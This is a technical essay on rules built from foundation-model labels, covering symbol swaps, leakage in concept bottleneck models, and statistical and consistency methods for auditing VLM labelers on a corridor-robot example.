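where C is the true value of the proposition, Ĉ is the labeler's output and Y is the verdict. In the table, I(C; Y) is 0 bits and I(Ĉ; Y) is 1 bit if Ĉ is the score. A score can also carry information about other propositions, such as a score for "box" that depends on whether people are talking. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) calls this interconcept leakage and finds that it usually harms interpretability less. It may even help a model correct its own errors.

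### Two names that change places

In the earlier example of a reasoning shortcut, p came to mean "carries a box" while the rule still sorted the clips correctly. A network can also confuse two symbols with each other. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that learns only from the correct actions may output "red light" whenever there is a pedestrian, since the car stops either way.

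A corridor version shows that more data would not help. Suppose the robot must wait if two people ahead are talking (t) or if someone ahead is carrying a box (c). A network learns to produce t and c, and the only feedback is whether the robot acted correctly. If the network learns them the wrong way round, the robot still acts correctly every time, because swapping t and c does not change the result of "t or c".

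| People are talking | Someone has a box | Network's t | Network's c | Correct action | Robot's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true | true | wait | wait |
| yes | no | false | true | wait | wait |
| no | yes | true | false | wait | wait |
| no | no | false | false | go | go |

The table covers every possible case, and the robot is right in all of them. Adding more clips would not reveal the swap, because exchanging t and c does not change the result of "or".

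The fault appears when someone reuses the symbols. Suppose the office decides that on urgent deliveries the robot may squeeze past a person with a box but must still wait for a conversation. The new rule is to wait only if t is true. In the second row, the robot drives through the conversation, and in the third it waits for a person with a box.

Marconato and colleagues point out that renaming each symbol after what it responds to can repair a network that has only shuffled the names, but not one that has merged two meanings into one symbol. Merging can be the easiest solution. In an example from Marra and colleagues, a network looks at three handwritten digits, and the only feedback is whether the first two add up to the third. The network can always meet this condition by reading every digit as 0.

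Rules over time have the same weakness. Marconato and colleagues describe a task in which an agent must reach a pickaxe and a gem before a door while always avoiding lava. The pickaxe and the gem play the same role, so a network that learns from rewards may swap them. A study of the temporal formulas common in such tasks found an extremely high number of possible shortcuts. Swaps did not harm learning on a single task, but they can make the symbols harder to reuse in other tasks.

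Networks tend to be confident about swapped symbols, so their probabilities don't reveal the swaps. One way to detect them is to train several networks on the same task and push them toward different solutions. The networks disagree about symbols whose meanings the task doesn't determine. In the car example, some would swap pedestrians and red lights and others would not, but all would agree on green lights. This doesn't remove the shortcut, but it shows people which symbols to distrust without requiring symbol labels.

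More shortcuts become possible if the system learns the rule as well as the symbols, because a wrong rule can then compensate for wrong symbols. Marconato and colleagues note that supervising the symbols can make them accurate without recovering the right rule. "Never carry a box" was a wrong rule, yet it fitted the clips with every box label correct.

### What a foundation model's own meanings add

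A prompted foundation model is not trained on the rule's answers, so learning the rule does not push it to swap "talking" and "box". Marconato and colleagues suggest that its symbols may have good meanings because matching a huge number of pictures with their captions requires a model to distinguish things like colors and shapes, which has much the same effect as supervising those symbols directly.

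They also warn against relying on this, because foundation models can fail to identify basic visual concepts, contradict themselves, and pick up shortcuts in their own training. As further evidence, Marconato and colleagues cite "symbol hallucination", but they misread Stein and colleagues in attributing it to prompted models. Stein and colleagues use the term for cases where their trained networks reach the right answer through wrong symbols.

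The verdicts can also influence what the symbols mean without any change to the model's weights. Suppose an engineer tries ten wordings of the question for p and keeps the one whose labels give the best-fitting rule. The model could be misreading that wording in a way that improves the fit. Selecting predicates by how well they separate the verdicts has the same effect, as in the example of the feature "addresses someone in a hostile way".

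### Concept bottleneck models

The best measurements of these problems come from concept bottleneck models. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) defines them as models that pass every prediction through intermediate concepts that people should ideally be able to understand. A concept is a proposition such as "has a red belly". One part, the concept extractor, scores an image on each concept. A second part, usually a weighted sum, turns those scores into an answer, such as a bird's species. The weights take the place of the rule. A person can read how much "red belly" contributed to the answer, then change its score and see the effect.

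In the original design, people label every concept in the training images. Because this is expensive, newer versions take the labels from CLIP, an object detector or a VLM that answers yes/no questions.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, tested what this substitution does to the concepts. They used three sets of images for which human-made or exact concept labels already existed:

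- Shapes3d has computer-drawn objects and 42 concepts, and the task is to detect a red pill shape.
- CelebA has photographs of celebrities and 39 concepts, such as smiling or wearing glasses, and the task is to predict the person's recorded gender.
- CUB has photographs of birds and 112 concepts, and the task is to name one of 200 species.

Every model used the same list of concepts, so differences in the results come from the labels and how the models learned from them. Debole and colleagues first compared the VLMs' labels with the reference labels. Each cell gives precision (the share of "yes" labels that were right), then recall (the share of true cases the VLM found), both averaged over concepts.

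| Dataset | CLIP | Grounding DINO (detector) | LLaVA-Phi3 (yes/no questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.13 / 0.13 |
| CelebA | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.69 / 0.67 |
| CUB | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The low scores on Shapes3d are surprising, because its concepts are plain colors and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial images looked too different from the VLMs' training data.

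They then trained complete models and measured five things. F1 for the final answer combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect. Concept AUC is the chance that an image with the concept scores higher than one without it, averaged over concepts. Leakage runs from 0 (none) to 1. Disentanglement is 1 if each learned concept predicts only one true concept, and 0 if it predicts all of them equally. Impurity rises when the learned concepts are related to each other in ways that the true ones are not, for example if a model predicts a beard from baldness. These are the main results for CelebA.

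| Source of the concept labels | F1, final answer | Concept AUC | Leakage | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| CLIP scores, used directly | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| CLIP scores, copied by a network | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 |

Every model trained on a VLM's labels matched or beat the human-supervised model on the final answer but learned much worse concepts. Someone choosing a model by its answers alone would therefore pick one of the models with the least trustworthy explanations.

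Results varied more on the other datasets. On Shapes3d, one CLIP-based model reached an F1 of 0.96 with a concept AUC of 0.31, while the models using LLaVA-Phi3 and Grounding DINO did little better than guessing on the final answer. On CUB, labels from Grounding DINO gave a concept AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.91 with human labels.

### How the leakage score works

To calculate the leakage score, Debole and colleagues sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, weakest first. They then train two simple classifiers to predict the answer, one from the first concept's true value and one from the model's score for it. They repeat this with the first two concepts, the first three, and so on through the whole list. If the classifier that uses the model's scores does better, those scores must contain information about the answer that the true values lack. The leakage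 score is the average of these advantages, with negative ones counted as zero, rescaled so that the maximum is 1.

On CelebA, the human-supervised model also leaked, and most of the leakage appeared to come from "big lips" and "bald". So training on human labels does not prevent leakage when the final layer receives scores.

A low leakage score does not always mean that a model's concepts explain its decisions. On Shapes3d, the model using Grounding DINO scored only 0.06, but its final answers were almost random, so its concepts held little information of any kind. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested four designs, using different leakage measures, and one scored almost exactly zero because it predicted the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. The blood cell classifier of Sinha and colleagues similarly gives half the weight to a direct prediction that bypasses the rules.

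### Are these results out of date?

Concept AUCs like 0.32 would mean that the scores were worse than random guessing, which gives 0.5. A follow-up, *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), reports more believable values on CelebA: 0.62 to 0.68 for the CLIP and Grounding DINO models, compared with 0.93 with human labels for all images. In both sets of figures, human supervision gives much higher concept AUCs while the final answers stay almost perfect, so the conclusion holds whichever set is right.

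The age of the VLMs is a larger problem. CLIP dates from 2021, and LLaVA-Phi3 was a small model chosen for efficiency. The 2026 follow-up still takes its VLM labels from CLIP and Grounding DINO. Nobody appears to have repeated the whole comparison with a current frontier VLM.

Two newer papers address part of this by comparing models' labels with human judgments. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis et al., 2026) checked a multimodal model's labels for bird concepts against the human labels in CUB. They matched 74 percent of the time when the model was given one image at a time, and 69 percent when it was given several in a grid. But the human labels are themselves poor, because a single non-expert made each one and some distinctions, such as between a red belly and a rufous one, are very fine. In *OmniTaskonomy* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol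 and Claude Opus 4.8 labeled test questions by the ability each one requires, and human reviewers accepted 94.5 percent of the labels they checked. The reviewers saw the models' label before deciding, which may have raised that figure, and sorting questions is a different task from saying whether two people are talking.

In the 2026 follow-up, human labels for only 340 CelebA images, 1.4 percent of the training set, gave a concept AUC of 0.81, well above the models that used VLM labels for the whole set. Debole and colleagues then combined the 340 labeled images with a VLM's embeddings, so that images with similar embeddings get similar labels. Concept accuracy was about the same on CelebA and clearly better on Shapes3d, and the probabilities became much more reliable on all four datasets. So a VLM that labels badly can still help spread good labels. On birds, however, Grounding DINO's labels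 for all images did better (0.91) than a model trained on 340 human-labeled images (0.84).

### When wrong labels ruin the answers

On CelebA, bad concepts did not harm the final answers, but other kinds of error do. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped each human concept label for birds with a fixed probability before training.

| Labels flipped in training | Concepts predicted correctly | Species predicted correctly | Species correct after people fix every concept |
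|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Flipping 10 percent of the labels lowered species accuracy by 16.6 points. On a second dataset, of animals, flipping 30 percent lowered accuracy by 9.4 points.

The results probably differ from those on CelebA because random flips are unrelated to the species, so they can only destroy information. A VLM's errors and scores can depend on anything visible in the picture, including whatever reveals the answer. Random errors make the answers worse, so they are easier to notice than the errors that most need checking, which may not make them worse at all.

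The last column of the table shows the accuracy when a person replaces every predicted concept with its true value for each new bird. With 40 percent of the labels flipped in training, the model still got almost half the species wrong even with these corrections, because its final layer had learned its weights from the bad labels. Correcting labels case by case fixes only the rule's inputs. To fix the rule itself, a person would have to correct the training labels and learn it again, or edit it by hand.

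Reading the weights helps here because someone who knows birds could notice the effects of noise. For Le Conte's sparrow, features that normally identify the bird, such as a gray back, lost most of their influence at 40 percent noise, and "orange upper tail" gained a negative weight.

The damage was also uneven, with about 23 percent of the concepts accounting for most of it. When 40 percent of the labels were wrong, the model got these concepts right only 40 percent of the time and the others almost 99 percent of the time, for an average of 85 percent. For 189 of the 200 species, the five most influential concepts all came from this vulnerable group, so the concepts that most influenced the decision were usually wrong despite the high average.

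Vulnerable concepts tended to be those with uncertain predictions, so people can find many of them without knowing the true labels. At 20 percent noise, correcting the ten most uncertain concepts for each bird raised accuracy from 50 to 82 percent, compared with 62 percent for correcting ten random ones. This relies on the model's wrong predictions being uncertain, which does not hold for swapped symbols.

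### Yes/no labels and long lists

Rounding each score to yes or no removes most of the room for leakage. In the earlier table, the difference between 0.7 and 0.9 for "carrying a box" revealed the verdict, but rounding turned both scores into "true". *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* states that leakage is impossible if the concept extractor learns without seeing the final answers and outputs only yes or no. Temporal-logic learners that take truth values as input have this protection, but systems that keep probabilities, such as the video scorer of Do and colleagues, do not.

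Both conditions matter. The CelebA model with a leakage score of 0.99 was trained on LLaVA-Phi3's yes/no answers, but its final layer used the scores of a network trained to copy those answers. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats rounding as an improvised limit on how much information gets through. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that training the two parts separately with yes/no concepts lowers performance because the parts cannot adapt to each other.

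A yes/no label can still leak a little information about the verdict, for example if the general mood of a clip affects whether the model outputs "yes" for "someone is carrying a box". Each label can carry at most one bit, but eight labels have 256 combinations, enough to give each of CUB's 200 species its own code.

Long vocabularies make this worse, because they can pass on nearly everything the model has extracted from the image. One version of CLIP represents each image or sentence as an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. After the embeddings are scaled to the same length, the similarity between an image and a sentence is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, so each sentence's score gives one linear equation about the image's embedding. The scores for 512 sufficiently different sentences therefore determine the whole embedding, whatever the sentences are about. The final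 layer could then use anything CLIP encodes, including things no sentence on the list mentions. Rounding the scores makes the equations less exact, but thousands of yes/no answers can still determine the embedding quite closely.

This fits what Debole and colleagues saw on CUB. Their models, which used only the dataset's 112 concepts, predicted species less well than the original publications had reported with vocabularies of up to ten thousand. Debole and colleagues suggest that a longer list retains more information about the answer even when its concepts are meaningless, and they cite work that used randomly generated concepts.

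A long list also gives a rule learner more chances to find a proposition that matches the verdicts by coincidence. Suppose there are twelve clips and each proposition is true or false at random for each clip. The chance that a given proposition matches all twelve verdicts is 1 in 4,096. The chance that at least one does is about 0.2 percent with ten propositions and 91 percent with ten thousand.

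One safeguard is to limit how many concepts affect each decision. De Santis and colleagues propose counting them, so that people can compare models that use the same number. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shortens the list of concepts. The method starts with an opaque classifier, the teacher, and a large pool of unnamed patterns that another network has found in the teacher's input. It then builds a small classifier by adding one pattern at a time. Each step finds the images on which the two classifiers differ most, identifies the parts of those images that the teacher uses and the small classifier ignores, and adds the pattern that best explains the difference.

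On five of six image datasets, this took 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a classifier that used the whole pool, with accuracy close to the teacher's. For news articles, it needed about 94 concepts instead of 31,477. Easy images needed only part of the list. Two concepts were enough to identify a gorilla with 90 percent confidence, while identifying a polar bear with 95 percent confidence took 14. The exception was skin lesions, which needed 135 concepts just to reach 90 percent of the small classifier's own best accuracy.

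A person can check the names of a few dozen concepts, but nobody would do that for thirty thousand. The concepts begin as unnamed patterns, though, so every name is a guess that someone has to test. Stammer and colleagues also say that their method aims to be faithful to the teacher, not to be correct. If the teacher relies on a shortcut, the short list of concepts will reproduce it, although a person may spot it more easily there. Yes/no concepts would reduce leakage further, but the list usually has to be longer to keep the same accuracy.

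### Has the opaque part only moved?

According to one objection, a readable rule over model-made labels explains nothing, because the judgment that matters now takes place inside the labeler.

The obvious reply is that without a rule, the whole decision is opaque. If a VLM labels the clip "rude" directly, people can only accept or reject that label. With a rule, the model answers smaller questions, such as whether a cylinder is metal, and people can often answer those themselves without understanding how Gemini processes images.

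This reply assumes that someone looks at the cylinder. A log that reads "p was true at step 3" looks the same whether the label is right or wrong, and people may skip the check when the name is plausible. Debole and colleagues describe a model that classifies a celebrity as male because it wrongly detects a necktie. The answer is correct and the explanation sounds sensible, so a reader may be more misled than if there were no explanation.

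A second defense is that people can test each named part separately. For example, they can collect frames in which someone does or does not pass between talkers and measure how often the labeler is right. An opaque model that only outputs "rude" has nothing as specific to test. Testing the parts would expose plain errors, and the first frame that shows a conversation and no box would expose the swap of t and c.

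Accuracy tests of single labels can miss leakage. The rounded labels for "carrying a box" were 100 percent correct, so the labeler would pass such a test even though the learner was reading the verdict from the scores. These tests also miss errors in how labels combine. An audit has to test the inputs the rule receives, on scenes like those the robot will meet. Such an audit is possible, but it has to be done separately from making the rule readable.

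The third defense is that human annotators cannot fully explain their labels either. People recognize a conversation at a glance but would struggle to say how. They also disagree with one another. When Stein and colleagues asked people about leaves in photographs, agreement was 0.05 on texture and 0.34 on shape, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. If human labels are an acceptable basis for a rule, it seems unfair to reject a model's labels only because nobody can trace how it produced them.

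That is a good answer to anyone who demands a full account of every label, but trust in human labels never depended on one. People who use the word "talking" have corrected one another's use of it all their lives, so they mostly mean the same thing by it and notice when somebody doesn't. Whether a model's use of a word matches theirs has to be measured, and on CelebA the measured gap was large. The quirks of a hundred annotators also partly cancel out, while one VLM applies the same quirks to every training clip and then to every new scene.

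The objection is therefore right that a readable rule does not explain how the labels arose, but the rule still lets a person check part of the judgment. How much depends on how the system is built. With p, yes/no labels, and a short vocabulary, the labeler decides something that two people watching the clip could agree on in seconds. If the predicate is evaluative, such as "someone behaves rudely", the labeler decides the whole case, and the rule adds only that this must never happen.

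## How can the labels themselves be checked?

People can check the labeler's p, "someone passes between two people who are talking", most directly by labeling some of the same frames and comparing their labels with the labeler's.

### How many human labels are enough?

If a person checks 100 frames in which nobody passes between the talkers and finds that the labeler returned false for all of them, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. At that rate, the labeler would get all 100 frames right with probability 0.97^100, or about 5 percent. In general, n cases without an error put the rate below about 3/n at 95 percent confidence.

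A rule that must hold in every frame needs a much lower rate. The last column applies the earlier calculation for 50-frame clips to the highest rate that each test does not rule out.

| Negative frames checked, no errors | False positive rate is below about | Polite clips that may still look rude |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 78% |
| 300 | 1% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A single error among the 3,000 frames would raise the bound from 0.1 to about 0.16 percent. Published checks are often far smaller. *VLAW* (2026) describes a robot-training system that uses a VLM to judge whether an attempt succeeded. The VLM's plain yes/no answers labeled too many failed attempts as successes, so the system counts a success only when the probability of "yes" exceeds 0.8. The developers checked this threshold on 40 hand-labeled attempts. Even if all 40 had been failures and the VLM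 had judged every one correctly, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 7 percent.

The table assumes that errors are independent, but errors in neighboring frames are not. The 3,000 frames might come from only 60 clips, and an error is likely to fill a whole clip, so it is safer to count clips. If the labeler never reports p in 60 polite clips of 50 frames, then fewer than about 5 percent of such clips look rude. This is the same bound as in the last row, but it requires no assumption about neighboring frames. A person can watch 60 short clips in an afternoon.

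### A sample for each predicate

A good result for p is not evidence that the labels for w, "a talker waves the passer-by through", are accurate. Waves are also rare. If one frame in a thousand shows one, a random sample of 3,000 frames contains about three, too few to estimate the labeler's miss rate. Showing that the miss rate is below 3 percent takes about 100 waves, or about 100,000 random frames.

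Reviewing only the frames that the labeler marked true measures how many of the reported waves are real, but it can't find the missed ones. Suppose 100,000 frames contain 100 waves and the labeler finds 70. The other 30 are among more than 99,000 frames marked false, and a random sample of 1,000 of those would include a missed wave less than a third of the time. Reviewers can instead look for candidates with another tool, such as a detector for raised hands, or ask colleagues to act out waves in front of the camera. Acted waves may be clearer than real ones, so testing on them may overstate the share of real waves that the labeler finds.

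A practical reason to keep the vocabulary short is that each added predicate adds a chance that one of the error bounds is wrong. With ten predicates, each tested at 95 percent confidence, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 50 percent. Keeping that chance to 5 percent, with an error bound of 0.1 percent for each predicate, takes about 5,300 error-free cases per predicate instead of 3,000.

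Even a large sample only measures how well the model's labels agree with those of the people who labeled it. It can't show leakage, and for an evaluative predicate such as "rude" it measures whether the model's labels match the annotators' norms.

### Rewording the question

Some checks need no human labels. If two wordings of the same question get different answers about the same frame, at least one answer is wrong, though matching answers can still both be wrong.

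Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, tested nine models on 26,850 chest X-ray questions and 92,856 rewordings of them. Rewording a question changed the answer in 3 to 37 percent of cases, depending on the model. Swapping in a synonym, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", changed the answer in 6 to 8 percent of cases, while reframing "Is there X?" as "Is there any sign of X?" changed it in 25 to 35 percent.

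MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, changed its answer under rewording in 9.4 percent of cases, about half as often as the smaller MedGemma-4B. But when the X-rays were replaced with blank images, 85 percent of its answers stayed the same, compared with 66 percent for the smaller model. Some of its consistency therefore seems to come from ignoring the picture. This trade-off between consistency and use of the image is not firmly established, because the smaller model was more consistent in another comparison from the same study.

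Training can also make a model's answers consistent but uninformative. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained only to answer rewordings of a question the same way learned to give the same answer to every question.

The blank-image test takes little compute and is worth running on any labeler, but only on frames where the proposition p holds. A labeler will usually answer "no" for p on a blank image and on most real frames, so its answers with and without the real image would mostly agree over all frames, even if the labeler is good.

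### Asking about the opposite

A labeler that answers by habit is less likely to pass a check that uses logically related questions. If it answers yes to both "someone passes between them" and "nobody passes between them", it contradicts itself. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) describes a VLM that identified a building as the Ulaanbaatar Department Store, then answered that nothing in the image clearly identified it as that store, rating its confidence at 4 out of 5 both times.

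Reversing the comparison in a question can expose a weakness that rewording it does not. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), the main models gave the same answer to eight wordings of a color question about 94 percent of the time. When a size question asked which object was smaller instead of larger, agreement was 48 to 54 percent, close to chance.

Gu, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs*, turn such checks into a score. For the corridor, the model would first answer a multiple-choice question: did the passer-by go between the talkers, behind them or in front? It would then answer yes or no to each option separately. Suppose it gives "behind" a probability of 0.8 in the multiple-choice question and 0.9 when asked about it alone, but also gives "between" 0.7 when asked about that alone. The score for "behind" is

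- joint yes/no value: √(0.9 × (1 − 0.7)) ≈ 0.52;
- consistency: √(0.8 × 0.52) ≈ 0.64.

If the model had given "between" only 0.1, as it should, the score would be 0.85. The method uses the option with the highest score.

Across eleven open models and two sets of images, this score ranked the models in nearly the same order as a measure based on correct answers (correlations of 0.96 and 0.97). The score is therefore useful for choosing a labeler, but less useful for deciding whether to trust its labels, because a model that always mistakes "behind" for "between" and firmly rejects "behind" would score close to 1.

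### Asking a second model

On a yes/no question, two wrong answers always match. What matters is how often two models err on the same frames.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. This overlap was larger between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions.

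Vision-language models (VLMs) often make the same mistakes as one another. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 VLMs from eight families on questions about photographs and found that their votes carried about as much information as three independent votes. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families, so combining models from different families helps only a little. On 2.5 percent of the questions, the weighted vote was always wrong although the best model was usually right. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) shows cases in which three separately trained VLMs confidently gave the same wrong answer without using the image. Models trained on similar pictures and captions probably learn many of the same assumptions about what is usual.

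A correlation of 0.53 makes a large difference. Suppose two labelers are each wrong on 5 percent of frames.

| | Independent errors | Correlation 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
| Frames where both are wrong | 0.25% | 2.8% |
| Error rate where they agree | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| Frames where they disagree | 9.5% | 4.5% |

Keeping only the frames where the two models agree would cut the error rate from 5 percent to 0.3 percent if their errors were independent, but only to 2.9 percent with correlated errors. Reviewing the disagreements by hand is still worthwhile, since checking that 4.5 percent of the frames would catch about 45 percent of the first model's errors.

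### Changing only the thing in question

A stronger check is to edit the image so that the correct answer changes and everything else stays the same. For p, the edited frame would show the passer-by between the talkers instead of behind them.

In *VisualFLIP*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 687 pairs of this kind, mostly from drawn scenes and puzzles. A model passes a pair only if it answers both images correctly. Of the 24 models tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash passed the most pairs, 81.2 percent, followed by Qwen3.6-Plus with 80.2 and GPT-5.5 with 78.6. On pairs that differ in position or orientation, the kind of change that matters for "between", no model passed more than 71 percent.

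They also showed ten models both images in one conversation, so that the first answer was still in view. Nine of the ten did worse. Qwen3.6-Plus often repeated its earlier answer, and its score fell from 80.2 to 49.3 percent. Labelers whose prompts include the previous step's labels, as pix2pred's do, may have the same problem.

Edited images can also show whether a model's labels reflect the image or what is usual. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) altered images of familiar things, for instance by changing how many wings an animal has. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3 percent on the originals to 46.7 percent on the altered images, and nearly all its wrong answers described the usual version. The prompts deliberately included reminders of what is usual, so an ordinary labeling question should reduce accuracy less. But norm violations are also unusual scenes, and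 a question that mentions "two people having a polite conversation" could have a similar effect.

Good image edits are hard to make. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), reviewers accepted only 54.5 percent of the generated images, and about half of the images meant to change an object's direction. Image generators also tend to produce what is usual. For a corridor scene, it may be easier to film two colleagues talking while a third walks behind them and then between them than to edit images.

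The reverse test makes changes that should not affect the answer. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) added motion blur, a lens smudge or a change of exposure to robot images. These edits changed 15 to 19 percent of one small VLM's answers and 26 to 33 percent of another's. A robot's camera will get smudged, so an audit on clean frames overstates how reliable the labels are.

### Probabilities and sets of labels

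People could use a labeler's probabilities to choose which labels to check, if those probabilities were well calibrated. In *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026), multimodal models often stated a confidence above 95 percent in wrong answers. Recalibrating the probabilities on human-labeled examples makes them accurate on average, but labels given a probability of 0.8 can still be right 95 percent of the time in open corridors and only 50 percent of the time where a pillar blocks the view.

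Training a model to state better-calibrated confidence doesn't remove this difficulty. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied what a model had written about the image and its reasoning, and tested whether its confidence changed. The original model's confidence in its perception barely changed in 64 to 73 percent of cases, compared with 70 to 79 percent after calibration training.

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee without requiring the probabilities to be right. It returns a set of labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 95 percent. It works as follows:

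1. People label 99 frames. Each frame gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the labeler gave to the correct label.
2. Sort the scores. For a 95 percent guarantee, the threshold is the 95th smallest, from (99 + 1) × 0.95. Say it is 0.7.
3. For a new frame, keep every label whose score is at most 0.7, meaning every label with a probability of at least 0.3.

If the labeler gives p a probability of 0.9, the set is {true}. If it gives p a probability of 0.6, "false" has a probability of 0.4, so the set is {true, false} and the system should treat the frame as undecided. The guarantee holds if the new frames come from the same mix of situations as the 99.

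The guarantee also holds only on average over all frames. Since p is false in nearly every frame, a system could meet a 95 percent target and still be wrong on every real crossing. Setting a separate threshold from frames where p is true prevents this, but requires finding enough of those frames. A 95 percent guarantee per frame is also too weak for checking G not p over 50 frames, because errors can accumulate across frames. Limiting the chance of any error in the clip to 5 percent takes a per-frame error rate of 0.1 percent, and therefore at least 999 labeled frames. Alternatively, each clip can count as one case, scored by its worst frame.

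Researchers have applied conformal prediction to other parts of the pipeline. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) uses it to translate instructions into temporal logic, and *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) uses it to learn formulas from examples. The second paper's experiments used the coordinates of a robot arm and discarded the images, so the guarantee does not cover a labeler's mistakes.

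### Correcting many labels with a few

Another approach corrects the totals and leaves wrong individual labels in place. Suppose a learner wants to know what share of 10,000 polite clips satisfies G not p. The model's labels give 36 percent, as in the example with scattered errors. People then watch a random 100 of these clips and find that 99 satisfy the rule, compared with 36 according to the model's labels. The simplest correction adds the 63-point difference to the overall figure, giving 99 percent.

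The corrected figure has a standard error of about 5 points, because the error depends on how often the model and the people disagree in the sample. The 100 human verdicts alone give the same 99 percent with a standard error of about 1 point. Ten thousand labels this bad add only noise. A correction helps when the model is usually right and the people catch a small, consistent bias. It also corrects only totals and doesn't identify which clips have wrong labels. A learner that compares thousands of formulas would reuse the same 100 clips for each one, and some wrong formula would look good by luck.

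Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how uncorrected model labels affect research conclusions. They repeated 37 text-labeling tasks from 21 social science studies with 18 language models, producing 13 million labels. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than another's. The conclusion differed from the one based on human labels in about 31 percent of cases for the best models and 50 percent for the smallest, usually because the test on model labels missed a real difference.

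Choosing among the tested models and prompt wordings could make 94.4 percent of hypotheses with no real effect look significant, and could reverse 68.3 percent of real differences. The risk of a wrong conclusion was greatest for results near the threshold of significance. The models were from 2025, and better ones should err less, but accuracy alone explained only a small part of the risk.

The 100 human labels alone produced false discoveries about 10 percent of the time, compared with 30 to 40 percent when researchers mixed them with model labels and made no correction. Formal corrections reduced false discoveries to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

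Rule learning has the same weakness if an engineer chooses a model or prompt wording based on the rule it produces. Baumann and colleagues recommend fixing these choices in advance and reporting every combination tried. For a learned norm, that means publishing the prompts alongside the formula, as well as the rules that the rejected prompts produced.

### Looking inside the labeler, or replacing it

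A labeler can supply evidence with each label, such as boxes around the people the label refers to. A reviewer can then see when it has boxed the wrong pair, but a correct box doesn't show that the judgment is correct or that it depended on the box. Sun and colleagues gave models crops and enlarged views of the altered part of each image. Enlarged views raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 11.8 points, and crops raised GPT-5's by 4.5. For most of the open models, the extra views left accuracy unchanged or lowered it.

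A small classifier trained on the VLM's labels, like the one Parac and colleagues use, is easier to test than the VLM itself. It runs fast enough to try on every recorded frame, and it stays the same until somebody retrains it. Because it copies the VLM's regular mistakes, testers have to compare its output with human labels rather than the VLM's. For "between", a geometric test on measured positions is even easier to check.

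Interpretability tools examine what happens inside the network. Sadanandan and Behzadan applied a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to MedGemma-4B. One feature responded to formal phrasing. The model was more likely to answer "no" when this feature was active, as with "Is there radiographic evidence of X?", and more likely to answer "yes" to casual wording. Removing the feature's effect fully reversed 23 of 158 answers that had changed when the question was reworded. Switching the feature off lowered the rate of changed answers from 15.6 to 10.8 percent but also lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Putting every question into one standard wording, which requires no access to the network's internals, lowered the rate to 12.4 percent.

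This partly explains why wording matters, but only in one layer of one small model. It doesn't show how the model interprets "pneumothorax", and nobody can run it on a closed model without the weights. For now, these tools can suggest what to test, such as whether formal wording shifts the labels for p, but they can't show that a labeler is reliable.

### When the model changes

An audit applies to the model tested. If the provider replaces the VLM, the text of the formula G not p stays the same, but p now means whatever the new model labels as p.

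The differences between versions can be large in either direction.

| Change | Test | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | both images of an edited pair right (Zhu and colleagues) | 28.4% | 57.2% |
| InternVL 3.0 to 3.5 | multiple choice with negated statements (Gu and colleagues) | 93.2% | 84.3% |
| InternVL2 to InternVL3 | questions about photographs (Bugaud) | 77.5% | 60.6% |

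InternVL3 did so badly in Bugaud's test that the setup may be partly to blame. But even an unchanged score would not show that the labels stayed the same, because two versions that are each wrong on 2 percent of frames can disagree on up to 4 percent if their errors fall on different frames.

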